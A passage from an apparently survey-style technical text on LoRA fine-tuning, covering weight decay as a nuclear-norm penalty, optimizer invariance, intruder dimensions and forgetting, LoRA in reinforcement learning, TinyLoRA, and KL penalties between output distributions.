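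Jang and colleagues credit this identity to Recht and colleagues (2010) and use it to show that, in LoRA, minimizing the loss with weight decay on the factors is equivalent to minimizing the loss plus λ‖BA‖_* over all products BA of rank at most r.

With s = 1, the penalty is √2 (about 1.41) for P and S, about 1.55 for the rotation T from the comparison of SVD coordinates, and 2 for Q. All four have the same Frobenius norm, but Q and T spread it over two directions, which raises their penalty and means that a rank-1 update cannot represent them.

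For other scales, the penalty is ‖ΔW‖_*/s. A developer who keeps α at 16 and raises the rank from 8 to 64 loosens the rank constraint but also lowers s from 2 to 0.25. At a fixed decay strength, the same update then incurs eight times the penalty.

The nuclear norm favors updates with few directions because it pulls every nonzero singular value toward zero with the same force, whereas a squared distance pulls only weakly on small values. Suppose the loss is ½‖ΔW − D‖², with D = diag(3, 0.5) and s = λ = 1. The nuclear-norm penalty subtracts 1 from each singular value, stopping at zero, and gives diag(2, 0). A penalty of ½‖ΔW‖² halves both values and gives diag(1.5, 0.25). *Weight decay induces low-rank attention layers* (Kobayashi, Akram and von Oswald, 2024) derives this contrast for a two-layer linear network. If λ is 3 or more, the factor penalty keeps the model exactly at its base. The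 squared distance never does this when the task calls for any change.

Weight decay on the LoRA factors pulls the model back toward its base, because the model is unchanged when the product of the factors is zero. Ordinary weight decay in full fine-tuning pulls the weights toward zero instead. It also favors a low nuclear norm when two attention matrices act through their product, as query and key do. The same identity applies there, but the norm is that of the whole product, including what the base model had already learned.

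### How closely training follows the nuclear norm

The identity describes the best pair of factors for a given product, and LoRA starts far from such a pair. With PEFT's default start and r = 8, half the squared norm of A₀ is about 1.33, while the nuclear norm of the product is zero. A pair is optimal when its factors are balanced, meaning BᵀB = AAᵀ. Under gradient descent with very small steps and the same learning rate η for both factors, the mismatch BᵀB − AAᵀ stays constant without weight decay. With weight decay λ, it shrinks to e^(−2ηλt) of its initial value after t steps.

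Kobayashi and colleagues prove that the gap between the factor penalty and the nuclear norm closes exponentially in this setting, as long as the factors stay bounded, but the rate can be very slow. With a learning rate of 0.0002 and a decay strength of 0.01, the mismatch between the factors shrinks by 0.4% in 1,000 steps. If the decay strength is 0.1, it shrinks by 33% in 10,000 steps. After a short LoRA run, the factors can therefore be almost as mismatched as they were at the start, although the mismatch matters less as the update grows. These figures are only a rough guide to practice because Adam changes the mismatch even without decay.

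The experiments by Kobayashi's team mostly concern training from scratch. In a small transformer trained with AdamW on a recall task, the mismatch between the value and output matrices disappeared faster with stronger weight decay, and the rank of their product fell. In the published weights of the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA 2, paired attention matrices were nearly balanced, and half the sum of their squared norms almost equaled the nuclear norm of their product. These results show that AdamW can reach the predicted state, but not that LoRA training usually does, because a typical LoRA run gives weight decay far fewer steps to act than pretraining does.

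In *LoRA Training Provably Converges to a Low-Rank Global Minimum*, Kim, Kim and Ryu (2025) tested the preference for few directions in fine-tuning. They put a nuclear-norm penalty on the update and trained the full query and value matrices of RoBERTa-base on the sentiment test SST-2, and those of a vision transformer on the image dataset CIFAR-100. The table gives the highest rank of any matrix's update, and a dash marks a penalty strength they didn't report.

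| Penalty strength λ | SST-2 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 749 | 752 |
| 0.0005 | – | 23 |
| 0.001 | 107 | 12 |
| 0.003 | – | 4 |
| 0.005 | 5 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 3 | – |
| 0.1 | 1 | – |

So the penalty produces low-rank updates in real models, and modest differences in its strength have large effects. But the team applied the nuclear norm directly, so the table doesn't show whether weight decay on the LoRA factors would produce the same updates.

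A separate run used LoRA itself, at rank 8 with λ = 0.01 on SST-2. From the usual start, with B at zero, training found a solution of low rank and small norm. From a large random start, it got stuck at a solution with high rank, large norm and poor test accuracy, which didn't happen from smaller random starts. This agrees with a theorem in the same paper that, under certain conditions on the curvature of the loss, any point where training can settle is either the best solution or a high-rank one far from it. By the paper's estimates, the conditions held for ranks 8 to 32 and failed at rank 64. Some of the closeness to the base model that might be attributed to the penalty therefore comes from starting there.

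Weight decay can also affect training after a developer switches it off. Jacobs, Zhou and Burkholz (2025), in *Mirror, Mirror of the Flow*, prove this for gradient descent with very small steps and a class of parameterizations. An update w = ba made of two numbers shows how it works. The speed at which w responds to a given slope of the loss is proportional to

b² + a² = √((b² − a²)² + 4w²).

If the mismatch b² − a² has size 1, this speed is 1 at w = 0 and about 4.1 at w = 2. If earlier decay has reduced the mismatch to 0.01, the speeds are 0.01 and about 4. An update already at w = 2 then grows about 400 times as fast as one starting from zero, so later training favors directions the update already uses.

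### One update, many pairs of factors

For any invertible r by r matrix G, the factors BG and G⁻¹A have the same product as B and A. Every such pair gives the same model, but the norms of the factors can differ, and so can the next training step.

Suppose b·a = 1, the loss has slope 1 with respect to this product, and the learning rate is 0.01. Gradient descent lowers b by 0.01a and a by 0.01b. Adam's first step lowers each by 0.01. The last column of the table shows an optimizer called LoRA-RITE.

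| Pair (b, a) | ½(b² + a²) | Product after gradient descent | After Adam | After LoRA-RITE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1 | 0.9801 | 0.9801 | 0.9801 |
| (10, 0.1) | 50.005 | 0 | 0.8991 | 0.9801 |

From the second pair, a single step of gradient descent wipes out the update. Adam reduces the difference but doesn't remove it, because its step changes the product by roughly η(|a| + |b|), which still depends on the pair. For larger ranks, the atlas proves that gradient descent treats two pairs alike if G is a rotation or reflection. Adam treats them alike only if G reorders the r components or flips their signs.

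Weight decay shrinks the product by the same percentage for both pairs, but its strength relative to the loss differs. With gradient descent, keeping the product at 1 despite decay requires a loss slope of λ for the pair (1, 1) but only about λ/50 for (10, 0.1), so the same decay setting is about fifty times weaker for the second pair. With Adam, it is about five times weaker.

Every ordinary LoRA run starts with a mismatched pair of factors. The atlas shows that this is unavoidable because their product starts at zero. Balanced factors with a zero product must both be zero, and then neither has any gradient. PiSSA can start with balanced factors only because its starting product is not zero.

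In *LoRA Done RITE*, Yen, Si and colleagues (2024) observed the consequences during training, when one factor's norm changed considerably and the other's hardly at all. They argue that scaling each entry separately, as Adam does, can't solve the problem, because G can mix the r components. Their optimizer, LoRA-RITE, splits each factor into perpendicular directions and a magnitude. It computes each factor's gradient as if the other factor had magnitude 1, normalizes the result with an r by r matrix, and divides it by the other factor's actual magnitude. For the pair (10, 0.1), this lowers b by 0.01/0.1 = 0.1 and a by 0.01/10 = 0.001. The new product is 9.9 × 0.099 = 0.9801, the same as for the pair (1, 1).

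On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, the instruction-tuned Gemma 7B scored 55.5% after training with LoRA-RITE, 50.6% with the next-best optimizer, and 48.4% with Adam. Such gaps can depend on hyperparameter tuning. The atlas cites a 2026 comparison by Lee and colleagues in which nine LoRA variants reached similar peak performance once each had a well-chosen learning rate.

Cesista, Simal and colleagues (2026), in *LoRA-Muon*, derive a closely related rule from Muon, an optimizer that replaces all nonzero singular values of the gradient with 1. With msign for that replacement, the weights change by

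−(η/2) · msign(∇L · P_A) − (η/2) · msign(P_B · ∇L).

Here P_A projects onto the input directions that A uses, and P_B onto the output directions that B uses. Every pair with the same product has the same projections, so the step doesn't depend on which pair is used. Cesista and colleagues show that a simplified version of LoRA-RITE takes the same step, although LoRA-Muon needs less memory.

All their measurements come from small models trained on TinyShakespeare, a short collection of Shakespeare's text. Multiplying one factor and dividing the other by the same large number barely changed which learning rates worked, and a rank-2 model had the same best learning rate as full-rank training. The invariance proofs for LoRA-RITE and LoRA-Muon require full-rank factors, but in fine-tuning B starts at zero. Adding a small constant avoids dividing by zero, but the atlas shows for a related optimizer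 that this brings back some dependence on which pair of factors is used.

LoRA-Muon also changes weight decay. Standard decay multiplies each factor by 1 − ηλ, so the product is multiplied by (1 − ηλ)². If ηλ is 0.01, the product is multiplied by 0.9801, whereas decaying it directly would multiply it by 0.99. LoRA-Muon instead multiplies each factor by √(1 − ηλ) and divides its training step by the same number. The decay then multiplies the product by exactly 1 − ηλ, and the main part of the product's training step keeps its size.

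With this optimizer, weight decay bounds the product's spectral norm instead of penalizing its nuclear norm. At each step, decay multiplies the spectral norm by 1 − ηλ, and the optimizer then adds at most η, so the norm can't rise above 1/λ, apart from a small second-order term. This limits the strongest direction of the update, however many other directions it uses. Q has a spectral norm of 1 and P and S have √2, so Q is now the closest of the three to the base model, whereas it was the farthest under the nuclear norm.

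## What models trained with LoRA learn and forget

In experiments, how much a model trained with LoRA forgets has varied with the task, the learning rate and the scale α. LoRA's cap on rank and weight decay on its factors are not enough to determine it.

### Less learning and less forgetting

In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-2-7B on programming and mathematics, using both continued pretraining and instruction fine-tuning for each. Continued pretraining used up to 20 billion tokens of Python code or mathematical web pages. Instruction fine-tuning used questions with answers, about 73 million tokens for code and 103 million for math. They applied LoRA to every matrix in each block, with α = 2r and ranks of 16, 64 and 256.

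"LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less" measures learning with HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, and GSM8K, a set of school math problems. It measures forgetting by the average score on three older multiple-choice tests of everyday reasoning and school science. The table gives the scores after 20 billion tokens of continued pretraining.

| Method | Code: HumanEval | Code: old tasks | Math: GSM8K | Math: old tasks |
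|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 16 | 16.2% | 63.5% | 15.8% | 63.7% |
| LoRA, rank 64 | 19.6% | 62.6% | 16.3% | 62.7% |
| LoRA, rank 256 | 22.4% | 61.7% | 20.2% | 61.6% |
| Full fine-tuning | 26.3% | 54.5% | 29.3% | 61.8% |

On code, LoRA learned less and forgot less than full fine-tuning, and raising the rank increased both learning and forgetting. On math, full fine-tuning learned far more than LoRA at any rank, yet forgot no more than LoRA at rank 256. The math pages consist largely of ordinary English sentences, which may be why training on them caused so little forgetting.

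A fairer comparison is between models that have learned about the same amount. Full fine-tuning reached 21.8% on HumanEval after only 4 billion tokens of code, and at that point it scored 59.9% on the old tasks. LoRA at rank 256 needed all 20 billion tokens to reach a similar HumanEval score, and it then scored 61.7% on the old tasks. This comparison reduces LoRA's advantage on the old tasks from 7.2 points to 1.8.

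In instruction fine-tuning on code, LoRA matched full fine-tuning on HumanEval and forgot much less. At rank 256, it scored 49.8% on HumanEval and 63.1% on the old tasks after four passes through the data. Full fine-tuning peaked at 49.7% on HumanEval after eight passes, when its score on the old tasks had fallen to 44.6%. On the math instructions, full fine-tuning had a slightly better trade-off between learning and forgetting.

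In the code pretraining runs, LoRA may have learned and forgotten less than full fine-tuning partly because its learning rate was too low. Biderman and colleagues searched for a good rate for each method, and in instruction fine-tuning LoRA's best rate was about ten times that of full fine-tuning. But their published settings for the code pretraining runs list the same rate, 0.00001, for both.

The team also tried weight decay and dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training. Neither reduced forgetting in full fine-tuning on the code instructions. But this weight decay pulls the weights toward zero, so the test doesn't compare LoRA with a penalty on distance from the base model. LoRA's outputs did stay closer to the base model's in variety. When each model wrote 50 solutions to every HumanEval problem, the LoRA models produced more distinct solutions than the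 fully fine-tuned one, though fewer than the base model. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026) cites a related finding that LoRA shifted token probabilities less than full fine-tuning did in instruction tuning.

### How LoRA adds strong new directions

Full fine-tuning spreads its changes over many directions. After just 250 million tokens in the code runs, capturing 90% of the variance in a typical update took 10 to 100 times as many directions as common LoRA ranks allow. Biderman and colleagues point out that low-rank solutions might still exist, since full fine-tuning does not favor them.

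For a given Frobenius norm, an update concentrated in fewer directions is stronger in each of them. A rank-1 update to a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix with Frobenius norm 64 has one nonzero singular value, 64. An update with the same norm spread evenly over all 4,096 directions has singular values of 1. If the base matrix's largest singular value is 20, the rank-1 update can create a new strongest direction, while the evenly spread update can't change any singular value by more than 1.

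Shuttleworth and colleagues looked for such new directions, the intruder dimensions, in a study whose revised version appeared at the NeurIPS conference in 2025. Their algorithm works on one matrix at a time:

1. Compute the singular value decompositions of the base matrix and the fine-tuned matrix.
2. Take the k strongest output directions of the fine-tuned matrix, usually the top ten.
3. Find the highest cosine similarity, ignoring sign, between each of these and any output direction of the base matrix.
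4. Count the direction as an intruder if that similarity is below a threshold ε.

The team added up the counts to get a total for each model. They did this for RoBERTa-base, which they fine-tuned on six classification tasks at ranks from 1 to 64, and for public versions of LLaMA-7B and LLaMA2-7B that other groups had trained on instructions, code or math. Many of these public versions came from Biderman's team.

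LoRA produced intruders in RoBERTa at ranks up to 16 and in LLaMA2-7B at ranks up to at least 256. A LLaMA2-7B model trained on math with rank 2,048 had none. Full fine-tuning almost never produced any among the top ten directions, with thresholds between 0.6 and 0.9. For code, LoRA and full fine-tuning had similar numbers of intruders when the count included weaker directions.

Low rank is only part of the reason intruders appear. Freezing A with all its singular values equal to 1 and training only B sharply reduced the number of strong intruders. Multiplying two trained matrices can amplify a direction that is already strong in both, so training A as well tends to concentrate the update in such directions.

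### Weakening the intruders

To test whether intruders cause forgetting, Shuttleworth and colleagues took the strongest one in each fine-tuned matrix, with singular value σ and directions u and v, and changed its strength without further training:

W′ = W₀ + ΔW + (λ − 1)σuvᵀ.

Setting λ = 1 changes nothing, and setting λ = 0 removes the intruder. Forgetting is the rise in loss on text similar to the pretraining data. The table shows percentage changes in test accuracy and in forgetting, including some of the less favorable cases. The task in QQP is to judge whether two questions mean the same thing, and in MNLI whether one sentence follows from another. MetaMathQA is the math instruction dataset.

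| Model and task | LoRA rank | λ | Accuracy | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, QQP | 8 | 0.7 | 0.0% | −33.2% |
| RoBERTa, MNLI | 1 | 0.1 | −18.7% | −13.3% |
| LLaMA2-7B, MetaMathQA | 256 | 0.3 | −0.1% | −33.3% |
| LLaMA2-7B, MetaMathQA | 16 | 0.3 | −15.0% | −46.5% |

Weakening the intruders slightly usually reduced forgetting somewhat, with little or no loss of accuracy. Weakening them strongly could be harmful at low ranks, where a single intruder accounts for much of what the model has learned.

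As a control, the team weakened a neighboring direction that came from the base model, and forgetting rose. But weakening an intruder mostly undoes part of the update and so moves the weights back toward the base model, while weakening a base-model direction moves them further away. The control therefore doesn't show that intruders are worse than other parts of the update. A better test would be to shrink the whole update until the weights had moved the same Frobenius distance.

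### When LoRA forgets more

With α = 2r, LoRA forgot less than full fine-tuning on all six RoBERTa tasks at about the same accuracy. But in runs on MNLI at rank 8, higher learning rates produced more intruders and more forgetting, although test accuracy was similar. At the highest rates, LoRA forgot more than full fine-tuning. Across these runs and their checkpoints, the rank correlation between the number of intruders and forgetting was 0.97 (1 means identical ordering). For the LLaMA2-7B models it was 0.59. A higher learning rate also makes the whole update larger, so the correlation alone can't separate the effect of intruders from the effect of distance from the base model.

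Fixing α at 8 caused a similar reversal. Even high-rank LoRA models had many intruders, and they forgot more than with α = 2r. A higher learning rate may explain this. The standard recipe keeps α times the learning rate at 0.0024. If the α = 8 runs also followed it, a rank-64 model would have had a learning rate of 0.0003 with α = 8, compared with 0.00001875 with α = 128. Under Adam, the weights' first steps would be the same size in both cases, but A would move 16 times as fast with α = 8. Freezing A reduced the number of intruders, so moving it faster could plausibly increase them.

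The two sets of runs may have differed in more than α. Full fine-tuning doesn't use α, yet its accuracy on MNLI was 86.2% in one set and 87.5% in the other.

A low rank therefore doesn't guarantee that a model stays close to its base. At the same rank and accuracy, LoRA can forget either less or more than full fine-tuning. Spreading the update over more directions may even help. Sawada and Goyal (2026) found in *Maximizing Capacity Utilization of LoRA Adapters for Mitigating the Learning-Forgetting Trade-off* that LoRA updates tend to have an effective rank far below the rank the developer chose. Effective rank estimates how many directions an update uses, so it is 1 for P = diag(√2, 0) and 2 for Q = diag(1, 1). Rewarding a higher effective rank during training lowered three models' perplexity on Wikipedia text at every tested rank of 16 or more. A nuclear-norm penalty instead favors updates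 that use fewer directions.

### One task after another

Shuttleworth and colleagues expected intruder dimensions to do more harm when a model learns several tasks in turn. They trained RoBERTa on six tasks, merging the LoRA update into the weights after each one and starting the next with new factors. Before testing each task, they retrained its small output layer, so the scores reflect what the rest of the network had retained. LoRA and full fine-tuning performed equally well on the first task. Performance on earlier tasks then fell faster with LoRA than with full fine-tuning at every rank, and fastest at the lowest ranks. Each task also added new intruder dimensions.

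*Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (Pandey, 2026) reports the opposite. When BERT-base, a relative of RoBERTa, was trained on four tasks in turn, its accuracy on earlier tasks fell by an average of 19.9 percentage points with full fine-tuning and 0.6 with rank-8 LoRA.

The LoRA models in that experiment had little to forget. Their final accuracy averaged 59.5%, against 64.5% for full fine-tuning. Adding back what each method forgot gives an average accuracy just after learning each task of about 79% for full fine-tuning and 60% for LoRA. Always choosing the more common answer would score about 60% on these four tasks. Pandey used a learning rate of 0.00002 for both methods, which suits full fine-tuning but is probably far too low for LoRA. Pandey found that forgetting dropped sharply once more than 95% of the weights were frozen,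 even without LoRA, and therefore attributes LoRA's reduced forgetting to the freezing rather than the low rank.

### LoRA against full fine-tuning in reinforcement learning

LoRA seems to work better for reinforcement learning than for supervised training on large datasets. Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* (September 2025) compared LoRA with full fine-tuning, searching for the best learning rate separately in every condition. In SFT, LoRA matched full fine-tuning on small and medium datasets but fell behind once the data exceeded what its factors could store. In RL on math problems, even rank 1 matched full fine-tuning. The main RL tests used Llama-3.1-8B because Qwen models had already been trained on data meant to improve their math, which makes it harder to tell what RL adds. Larger runs with Qwen3-8B-Base gave similar results.

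The report explains this with a bound on how much an answer can teach the model. For one sampled answer, the RL update is

G = Adv · ∇log p(answer),

where Adv is the advantage and p(answer) is the probability the model gives to that answer. Given the training history, the gradient on the right depends on the model and the sampled answer but not on the scoring rule. Everything G can reveal about the scoring rule must therefore come through the advantage. If the advantage takes one of B values, that is at most log₂ B bits, or one bit when answers are simply right or wrong. SFT can supply information with every token.

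One of the runs used about 10,000 problems with 32 answers each, so at one bit per answer it could supply at most about 320,000 bits. A rank-1 LoRA for this model has about 3 million trainable numbers, more than enough to store that information. This comparison only covers storage, so it doesn't show whether gradient descent will find a good low-rank solution or how much that solution will change the model's other behavior.

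Later comparisons have more mixed results. In *Evaluating Parameter Efficient Methods for RLVR*, Yin, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-weight DeepSeek model on math with RL. Its average score was 40.5% before training, 44.9% after full fine-tuning, 42.5% with rank-32 LoRA and 40.5% with rank-1 LoRA. They conclude that very small updates can't support complex reasoning.

That conclusion goes beyond the evidence. The main comparison used a learning rate of 0.00001 for every method, and the other rates the team tried were lower. Thinking Machines Lab, however, found that LoRA's best learning rate in RL was about ten times that of full fine-tuning. The reported averages also don't match the means of the six benchmark scores listed beside them. Those means are 36.6% for both the untrained model and rank-32 LoRA, 38.8% for full fine-tuning and 34.5% for rank-1 LoRA. By these means,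 LoRA produced no overall improvement, which a learning rate that was too low could explain.

The experiment also included MiLoRA, which starts in weak directions, whereas PiSSA starts in strong ones. PiSSA ended at 0.2% and MiLoRA at 18.0%, so starting in strong directions can't be the whole explanation for PiSSA's collapse in RL. Yin and colleagues suggest that MiLoRA's starting values are so small that the gradient soon turns its update toward the strong directions. But ordinary LoRA starts with an update of exactly zero and did not collapse.

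Two studies tested LoRA with other kinds of training signal. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), language models graded answers against written criteria. Full fine-tuning scored 0.296, 0.317 and 0.330 under three grading set-ups, while rank-32 LoRA scored 0.295 under all of them and wrote answers two to four times shorter. The study attributes this to LoRA's limited capacity, but training LoRA too slowly could produce the same pattern. *SRPO* (2026) trained a model on its own reflections and answers, and rank-128 LoRA reached 97.8% of full fine-tuning's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition. The gap is about half a problem on the 30-problem test. The LoRA survey by Li and colleagues cites an earlier experiment with human feedback in which LoRA matched or slightly beat full fine-tuning on LLaMA-7B.

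### Training thirteen numbers

Even rank-1 LoRA trains millions of numbers in a large model. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, went much lower with a method called TinyLoRA. It replaces the small trained matrix R of LoRA-XS with a weighted sum of fixed random matrices:

ΔW = UᵣΣᵣ(v₁R₁ + … + vᵤRᵤ)Vᵣᵀ.

Training adjusts only the weights v₁ to vᵤ in this sum, and many matrices in the model can share them. The main experiments used r = 2. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct has 196 matrices to adapt, so with 13 trained numbers, about 15 matrices share each number.

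Training those 13 numbers with RL on GSM8K raised the model's accuracy from 76% to 91%, and training 120 numbers raised it to 95%. SFT reached only 83% and 84% at the same sizes. Morris and colleagues searched for the best learning rate at each size and averaged the results over three random seeds.

The GSM8K results were more modest in a second evaluation, after training on harder problems. Another team measured the values in the first and last rows.

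| Numbers trained with RL | GSM8K | Average of six math benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.2% | 40.3% |
| 13 | 91.8% | 50.1% |
| 196 | 92.2% | 53.2% |
| All 7.6 billion | 91.7% | 55.2% |

Before fine-tuning, the model scores 88.2% here instead of 76%. Different prompts or rules for reading the final answer could cause this gap, in which case part of the 15-point gain may come from learning to present answers in the expected form. The gain on the broader set of benchmarks is harder to explain this way, since training 13 parameters gave about two-thirds of the improvement from full fine-tuning.

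Morris and colleagues explain the difference between RL and SFT in terms of information, much as Thinking Machines Lab does, and add an argument about noise. SFT trains the model to imitate every token of a written solution, including wording irrelevant to solving the problem. In RL, features that lead to correct answers correlate with high rewards, so their effects add up over many samples, while the effects of irrelevant features tend to cancel.

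This could explain why RL needs fewer parameters, but not why 13 are enough. The GSM8K run made three passes over 7,500 problems, with four answers to each problem per pass, so the rewards could carry up to 90,000 bits, while 13 parameters in a 16-bit format hold only 208 bits.

A dense training signal does not have to be an obstacle either. In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) first trained a LoRA model with RL. They then trained a TinyLoRA model on answers it generated itself, with feedback from the LoRA model on every token. On math, this gave 10% higher rewards than training TinyLoRA directly with RL for the same number of steps. The TinyLoRA models kept 84% to 97% of the LoRA models' performance across math, programming, general knowledge and database queries. Part of SFT's disadvantage may therefore come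 from training on answers the model did not generate itself, as Morris and colleagues also suggest.

### Why a count of trained numbers doesn't measure the change in behavior

Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already has the knowledge needed to solve the problems and that training mainly changes its style, for instance by making its solutions longer. Qwen's pretraining data may have included examples similar to the test problems, which may have helped. Llama models needed roughly ten times as many trained parameters as Qwen models to reach the same performance, and barely improved with fewer than five. Larger models needed fewer trained parameters than smaller ones.

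Training a few parameters can be enough to bring out an ability the base model already has. The number of trained parameters limits the directions in which the weights can move, but not how far they move or how strongly the outputs respond. For example, suppose W₀ = diag(10, 1) and TinyLoRA has one trained parameter, v, and a fixed matrix R₁ with rows (0.5, −1) and (1, 0.5). The update is then v times the matrix with rows (5, −10) and (1, 0.5). Setting v to 0.1 moves the weights by a Frobenius distance of about 1.1, and setting it to 100 moves them by about 1,124.

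Training a single number can also reverse a model's behavior. Suppose a model refuses a request 99 times in 100 because its score for refusing is 4.6 higher than its score for complying. If the trained number lowers the score for refusing by 9.2, the model complies 99 times in 100. Counting only these two outcomes, the KL divergence between the base and trained models is about 4.5 in either direction, much larger than in the earlier example where refusals fell to half.

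TinyLoRA trains 13 numbers, but before rounding, its update generally changes nearly every entry in all 196 matrices. Measured by the number of changed weights, the model is about as far from its base as it can be. Morris and colleagues tracked a KL divergence during training, but it compared the copy of the model that generated answers with the copy that learned from them, to check that the software kept the two in sync. Measuring how much training changed Qwen's behavior would require comparing the trained model's output distributions with the base model's, on prompts outside mathematics as well.

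## Distances between output distributions

A KL penalty applies to the probabilities a model gives to its answers, whatever weights produce them. The smallest penalty for a new behavior therefore depends mainly on how often the base model already shows it.

### The best policy under a KL penalty

For a single prompt, let π₀(y) be the base model's probability of answer y, and r(y) the reward for it. RL with a reverse KL penalty of strength β maximizes

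J(π) = E[r(y)] − β · KL(π‖π₀),

where E averages over answers from the policy π. To find the best policy, Lambert rewrites this objective as a single divergence. Define

π*(y) = π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities sum to 1. Then log π₀(y) = log π*(y) − r(y)/β + log Z. Substituting this into KL(π‖π₀) cancels the reward and leaves

J(π) = β · log Z − β · KL(π‖π*).

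Z doesn't depend on π, and a KL divergence is zero only when its two distributions are identical. The best policy is therefore π*, which is the base model with each answer's probability multiplied by exp(r/β) and then rescaled.

Two answers with equal rewards keep the same relative probability. If the reward is 1 for correct answers and 0 for the rest, every correct answer's probability grows by the same percentage. Common correct answers therefore gain more probability than rare ones, a result that *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning* (2025) also derives.

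With such a reward, the optimal policy multiplies the base model's odds of success by exp(1/β), where β is the penalty's strength. For β = 0.1, that is a factor of about 22,000. A base model that succeeds half the time would then succeed 99.995% of the time, but one that succeeds once in a million tries would reach only 2.2%. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) points out that β therefore means little on its own. A 90% success rate corresponds to a β of about 0.23 if the base model succeeds 10% of the time, and about 0.46 if it succeeds half the time.

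According to Lambert's *Lecture 10*, the first project to apply RL from human feedback to language models set a target for the KL divergence and adjusted β by up to 2% per update to reach it, instead of choosing β directly. Later projects mostly used a small fixed β. Several 2026 recipes for models that use tools over many turns, including those for GLM-5 and Kimi K3, do not penalize distance from the base model. They instead limit how far the model in training moves from the slightly older copy that generated the training answers.

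### Why rare behaviors have a high cost

Let S be a set of answers, such as all correct ones, and p the base model's probability of giving an answer in S. Within S, π₀(y) equals p times π₀(y|S), the base model's distribution over answers once we discard everything outside S. For any policy that always answers from S, this gives

KL(π‖π₀) = KL(π‖π₀(·|S)) + log(1/p).

The first term is zero when π matches π₀(·|S) and positive otherwise. So the lowest reverse KL at which a behavior can become certain is log(1/p), and the policy that reaches it is the base model with all other answers filtered out. Shenfeld and colleagues state this as a lemma and note that rejection sampling, which draws answers and keeps only the successful ones, produces exactly this distribution.

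With natural logarithms, KL is measured in nats. Making an outcome certain requires a KL of 0.69 nats if its base probability is 0.5, and 13.8 nats if it is one in a million. Each halving of the base probability adds 0.69 nats. The behaviors that require little KL are therefore the ones the base model already shows some of the time, including unwanted ones.

If a behavior only has to reach a probability μ, Dymetman gives the lowest reverse KL as

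μ · log(μ/p) + (1 − μ) · log((1 − μ)/(1 − p)).

The lowest forward KL has the same form with μ and p exchanged. The table compares the two directions in nats.

| Base probability | Reverse KL at 99% | Reverse KL at 100% | Forward KL at 99% | Forward KL at 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.64 | 0.69 | 1.61 | infinite |
| 0.01 | 4.50 | 4.61 | 4.50 | infinite |
| 0.000001 | 13.6 | 13.8 | 4.61 | infinite |

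Forward KL averages log(π₀/π) over the base model's answers, so it becomes infinite when the tuned model assigns zero probability to every answer except the new behavior. Otherwise, it hardly depends on how rare the behavior was in the base model. Raising the behavior's probability to 99% gives about the same forward KL whether it started at one in a hundred or one in a million, because in both cases nearly all of the base model's probability was on other answers, which now share the remaining 1%.

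The choice between forward and reverse KL can change what a penalized model learns. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) splits each divergence into three parts: the change in success rate, the change within correct answers, and the change within incorrect answers. The last two are zero at the optimum, so only the success rate remains to be solved for. With a penalty coefficient of β = 0.1 and a base success rate of one in a million, the optimal rate is 2.2% under reverse KL and about 90% under forward KL. With a base rate of one half, reverse KL gives the higher optimal rate, 99.995% compared with about 95%. The optimal rate is below 100% under both penalties.

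These figures describe the best possible policies, which on-policy RL may never find if it has to start from such rare answers.

### Tokens and samples

No one can add up a KL divergence over every possible answer, but a language model's structure helps. Because an answer's probability is a product over its tokens, the divergence is a sum over them:

KL(π‖π₀) = E[Σₜ KL(π(·|y₍<t₎) ‖ π₀(·|y₍<t₎))].

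Here y₍<t₎ is the prompt and the answer before position t, and E averages over answers sampled from the tuned model, or from the base model for forward KL. At each position, the software can compute the inner divergence exactly from both models' probabilities for every possible next token. Only the preceding text has to be sampled.

Because the KL terms for each token add up, small changes in style can produce as large a total as a drastic change in content. A shift of 0.01 nats per token comes to 10 nats over a 1,000-token answer, while making a one-in-a-million behavior certain takes about 13.8 nats. Dividing by length removes this effect, but it also makes a decisive change in a few tokens look small if the answer is long. Papers therefore need to state whether a KL value is per token or per answer.

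Many training programs estimate the KL divergence using only the difference between the two models' total log-probabilities for each sampled answer. This estimate is correct on average but can be far off for a single sample, or even negative. In the earlier example, where refusals fall from 99% to 50%, an answer that complies gives log(0.5/0.01) = 3.91 and a refusal gives log(0.5/0.99) = −0.68. Their average is the true value, 1.61.

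A common alternative, due to Schulman, computes ρ − 1 − log ρ, where ρ = π₀(y)/π(y). For the same two samples it gives 2.93 and 0.30. The average is still 1.61, but the values are never negative and vary less.

Sampling can still miss rare changes. If the tuned model gives a dangerous answer once in 1,000 tries, a batch of 100 samples will contain no such answer about 90% of the time.

### The link to the Fisher matrix

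To derive the earlier approximation KL ≈ ½δᵀFδ, write the log-probability of an answer after a small weight change δ as

log π(y; θ + δ) ≈ log π(y; θ) + gᵀδ + ½δᵀHδ,

where g and H are the first and second derivatives of the log-probability with respect to the weights. Averaging over answers from the original model gives

KL ≈ −E[g]ᵀδ − ½δᵀE[H]δ.

The probabilities sum to 1 for all weights, so the derivatives of that sum are zero. The first derivative gives E[g] = 0, and the second gives E[H] = −E[ggᵀ]. What remains is

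KL ≈ ½δᵀFδ, with F = E[ggᵀ],

and F is the Fisher matrix. Exchanging the two distributions only affects terms of third order and higher, which is why forward and reverse KL agree for small changes.

The two directions of KL can differ greatly for large changes, and the Fisher approximation can be badly wrong about both. In an earlier example, lowering a model's score for refusing by 9.2 turned 99% refusals into 99% compliance, a KL of about 4.5 nats. The Fisher value for that score is 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099 at the base model, so the approximation gives only 0.42 nats. It underestimates the KL by a factor of about ten because small score changes barely affect the probabilities when the base model is nearly certain. The same problem affects EWC, which Shenfeld and colleagues describe as an approximation to minimizing KL.

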